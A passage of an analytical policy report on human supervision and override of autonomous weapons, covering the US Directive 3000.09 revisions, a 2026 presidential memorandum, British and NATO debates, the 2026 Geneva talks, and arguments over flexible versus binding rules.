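Some of these changes made the policy stricter. Scharre reads the new limit on area as meaning that the Pentagon can't field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. The limit sets no maximum, however, so a weapon that operates across an ocean for a month might still be allowed. Officials who buy a weapon must now also record why it doesn't need the senior review, which makes it harder for a weapon to skip that review unnoticed.

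The wider exemption matters most for the override. Under the 2012 text, exempt weapons had people nearby who, as Scharre notes, could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. A remote supervisor needs a working link to do this. The 2023 definitions partly address this by requiring operator-supervised weapons to be designed so that operators can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon fails. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, so a remote weapon that keeps firing once its link is jammed arguably isn't operator-supervised and shouldn't qualify for the exemption. Designers could solve the problem with a second link, or perhaps by making the weapon hold fire when it loses contact.

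The exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles is also looser in that it doesn't require the attack to be fast or massive. If a crewed patrol boat took four minutes to reach an armed robot boat, a supervisor would have time to approve or refuse a shot, yet the Pentagon wouldn't need a senior review to equip the robot boat to fire by default. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the revision had made it easier to develop a robot dog with a cannon, provided that the cannon defends the robot against equipment and not people.

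The 2023 text deleted the rule on lost links, but its definitions preserve much of the rule's effect. Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous drone that could move on to a new target after losing its link didn't qualify for the ordinary approval process. Under the 2023 text, a drone designed to do this has an autonomous mode, so an attack drone would normally still need the senior review. Engineers could find the old rule in one sentence, but now they have to work out the requirement from the definitions.

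The limits on time and area partly replace supervision. Suppose a drone is authorized to hunt for trucks for 30 minutes and loses its link after five. The 2023 text doesn't require it to stop then, so it can continue without a supervisor for the other 25 minutes. When the 30 minutes are up, it has to break off any unfinished attack because it can't receive further input from the operator.

Critics focused on the directive's loopholes. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and to limit waivers. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, its partner in that analysis, argued that the directive could help the development of autonomous weapons instead of controlling it. This criticism has some merit, since a clear procedure makes approval easier to obtain, although it also makes it harder to avoid. However, a waiver removes only the senior review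 and its checklist, and the separate paragraphs on human judgement and legal review still apply.

Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but also no official statement ruling this out.

### The memorandum of June 2026

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The 90 days ended on 3 September. By the start of December there was no public sign of a revised directive, so the 2023 version presumably still applied.

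The memorandum gives few instructions about what the update should change. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it requires all AI in national security to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This does not necessarily require live supervision, because corrective action could mean calling off a drone in flight or repairing its software a week later. The memorandum has no rule for systems that lose their communications link.

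The policy requires that no company be able to disable an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement followed a dispute described in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The AI company Anthropic wanted a contract that kept its technology out of fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Directive 3000.09 permits such weapons, so a supplier that objects to them has to seek a contractual promise that its technology won't be used in them.

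Other official documents suggest that the Pentagon wants to keep the option of using fully autonomous systems. Its targeting manual, revised in April 2026, warns that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. The manual also calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commands US special operations forces, was more cautious. AP reported that he could imagine AI choosing targets one day, but only if people were confident that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

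### The British debate

In mid-2026, British defence officials were similarly discussing whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose the targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. One official told the newspaper that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO members were also debating whether to relax such limits.

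Lifting the human-in-the-loop requirement could produce two very different policies. Software might choose each target while a supervisor keeps a veto, or with nobody able to intervene. A minister could truthfully describe either as ending the requirement, so the debate needs to cover what would replace it.

The official's argument about adversaries is also incomplete. If an enemy uses unsupervised weapons, British forces need a defence against them, which may well include a supervised automatic gun. But that need doesn't show that a British drone should be able to attack trucks without a person's approval. Jamming is a stronger argument for allowing this, because it can cut the drone off from the person who would give approval.

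Britain can set its own policy on supervision and override. In 2023 the Harvard clinic listed it among the countries that had resisted a binding treaty since talks began in 2014, along with the United States, China, Russia, Israel, India and others.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have held most of their talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so one country can block a new protocol.

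Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules for autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that they did not settle whether the rules should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict these weapons. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

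The conference ran from 16 to 20 November and ended after 4 a.m. the next day. Diplomats said Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the final compromise gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol.

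Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this significant and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. But the UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026, and Human Rights Watch accused governments of putting the problem off. The expert group's task has progressed from discussing rules to writing them, but any country that opposes binding rules can still refuse them in 2028.

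The countries that use such weapons overlap with those that want to restrict them. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Ukraine supported a protocol or was willing to accept one. Yet Ukraine's former defence minister says the country has tested drones that choose their own targets and have no link to a pilot. Russia obstructed stricter rules, but its own officials' description of human control would rule out V2U drones without a modem if it became binding.

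Brazil's ambassador complained that the technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Some observers and former military officers want governments to prepare for talks outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Governments negotiated the anti-personnel landmine treaty this way in the 1990s. No country could veto it, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

### What the Red Cross and campaigners want

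The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly. It also wants restrictions on how countries develop and use all other autonomous weapons. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons, and in November the ICRC urged governments to act on it.

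The proposed bans on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people would both apply even if a human could override the weapon. The first would apply because a supervisor doesn't make an unpredictable weapon predictable. The second would prohibit a gun that selects people as targets even if a guard could stop it. This is much stricter than the American rule, which requires only a senior review for such a gun. A gun that fires at incoming missiles would be restricted rather than banned, and a duty to keep it under effective supervision would belong among those restrictions.

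The international campaign Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons that humans can't meaningfully control. "Meaningful human control" is the usual alternative to the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security considers the two about equally ambiguous, but they can lead to different results. Suppose a commander studies a stretch of road for an hour, sees only military traffic and then launches a drone that has no receiver. The commander has clearly exercised judgment, but it is harder to call this control, because the commander can do nothing if a bus appears after the launch.

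A government could argue that setting the area, duration and target type is a form of control. A treaty that used the word "control" without defining it would allow this argument, but one that required "the ability to stop an attack after launch" would not.

### Whether an override must exist and work

The texts with legal or official force give little assurance that a supervisor will be able to stop an attack.

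| Text | Must an override exist? | Must it work in time? | What if the link fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2012 | Operators must be able to deactivate functions, but not necessarily after launch | Only for supervised weapons | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms may not select new targets |
| US directive, 2023 | As in 2012, with a stronger principle for deployed AI | Only for supervised weapons | No specific rule, but the limits on time and area still apply |
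| US memorandum, 2026 | AI must be controllable | No time given | No rule |
| Geneva mandate, 2026 | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |

The requirement for supervised weapons is the best of these because it links the override to preventing unacceptable damage. But it does not account for the time a person needs to recognise a mistake. The maker of a diving munition with a four-second window could claim that it meets the definition because a stop command sent immediately would arrive before impact, even though nobody would have time to check the target first.

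A better rule would require the armed force to show that trained operators, using the real equipment and facing the expected number of targets, catch wrong targets in time. The 2023 directive contains part of this requirement: before the armed forces can use a weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that its controls and training have demonstrably allowed operators to exercise appropriate judgement. But that check does not cover the exempt defensive weapons, which leave operators the least time.

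Any rule for drones that lose contact with their supervisor has to weigh the drone's resistance to jamming against the supervisor's power to stop it. The 2012 rule was a sensible compromise because it let a drone finish an attack on a target that a person had already selected, but not look for another. It worked less well for targets that can change, such as a petrol station that fills with people while the drone is in flight.

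### Flexible or binding rules

The main argument for a flexible standard is that a precise one would fit some weapons badly. Suppose a treaty gave every supervisor at least 15 seconds to examine each target. The ship's crew in the earlier example have only about seven seconds to examine the fastest missile, so the treaty would forbid the ship to defend itself automatically. A sentry gun that gives its operator three minutes would comply, even if the operator was asleep.

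Flexible rules are also easier to update. The United States intends to review its directive every year, while changing a treaty could take a decade of talks. And governments that build autonomous weapons are more likely to accept a standard that leaves them some choice. If the United States, Russia and Israel did not join a strict treaty, it would not bind some of the countries most likely to use these weapons.

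One argument for binding rules is that, under a national policy, the government that wants the weapon decides what is "appropriate", usually in secret. It can also relax the policy when a war makes that attractive, which is when civilians most need protection. The Pentagon widened its exemption in 2023 without asking any other country, and Britain could drop its rule on target selection just as easily.

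A binding rule that every drone must have a receiver would also influence purchases early, because engineers could design the receiver in from the start. Under a rule that requires only appropriate human judgement, a buyer could leave the receiver out to save weight and money.

The British official's remark about adversaries can support arguments for or against a treaty. If an enemy would break any treaty, joining one could put an army at a disadvantage. But if each government is relaxing its rules mainly because it expects the others to do so, a treaty could let them all keep stricter rules than any would keep alone, provided they can detect cheating.

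Some rules would be easier to verify than others. Ukrainian investigators could see from wreckage that a drone had no modem or antenna, so a ban on attack drones without a receiver would be fairly easy to check. Wreckage wouldn't show whether a supervisor had enough time or was paying attention, so checking a rule about that would require access to the armed force's own logs. A software setting that switches a weapon from needing a supervisor's approval to attacking unless the supervisor vetoes the attack would be harder still to detect, because it leaves the hardware unchanged.

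How precise a rule is and whether it is legally binding are separate choices, although debates often treat them as one. A binding treaty that required only "appropriate" human judgement would add little, and the Pentagon could adopt an exact rule on lost communications links without any treaty. The expert group therefore has to decide how precise its rules will be, as well as whether its instrument will be a protocol.

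A precise and binding rule is probably most promising for drones that search for vehicles in areas where civilians are likely to be. A treaty could require these drones to have a receiver, give their supervisors a tested amount of time to intervene, and select no new targets after losing their link. Separate rules for defending ships and bases against missiles would avoid the problem with the 15-second minimum. The limits on drones would put armies at a real military disadvantage, since jamming would stop more of their attacks. Russia and Ukraine are both developing drones that can attack despite jamming, so they would be among the hardest countries to persuade while the war continues.
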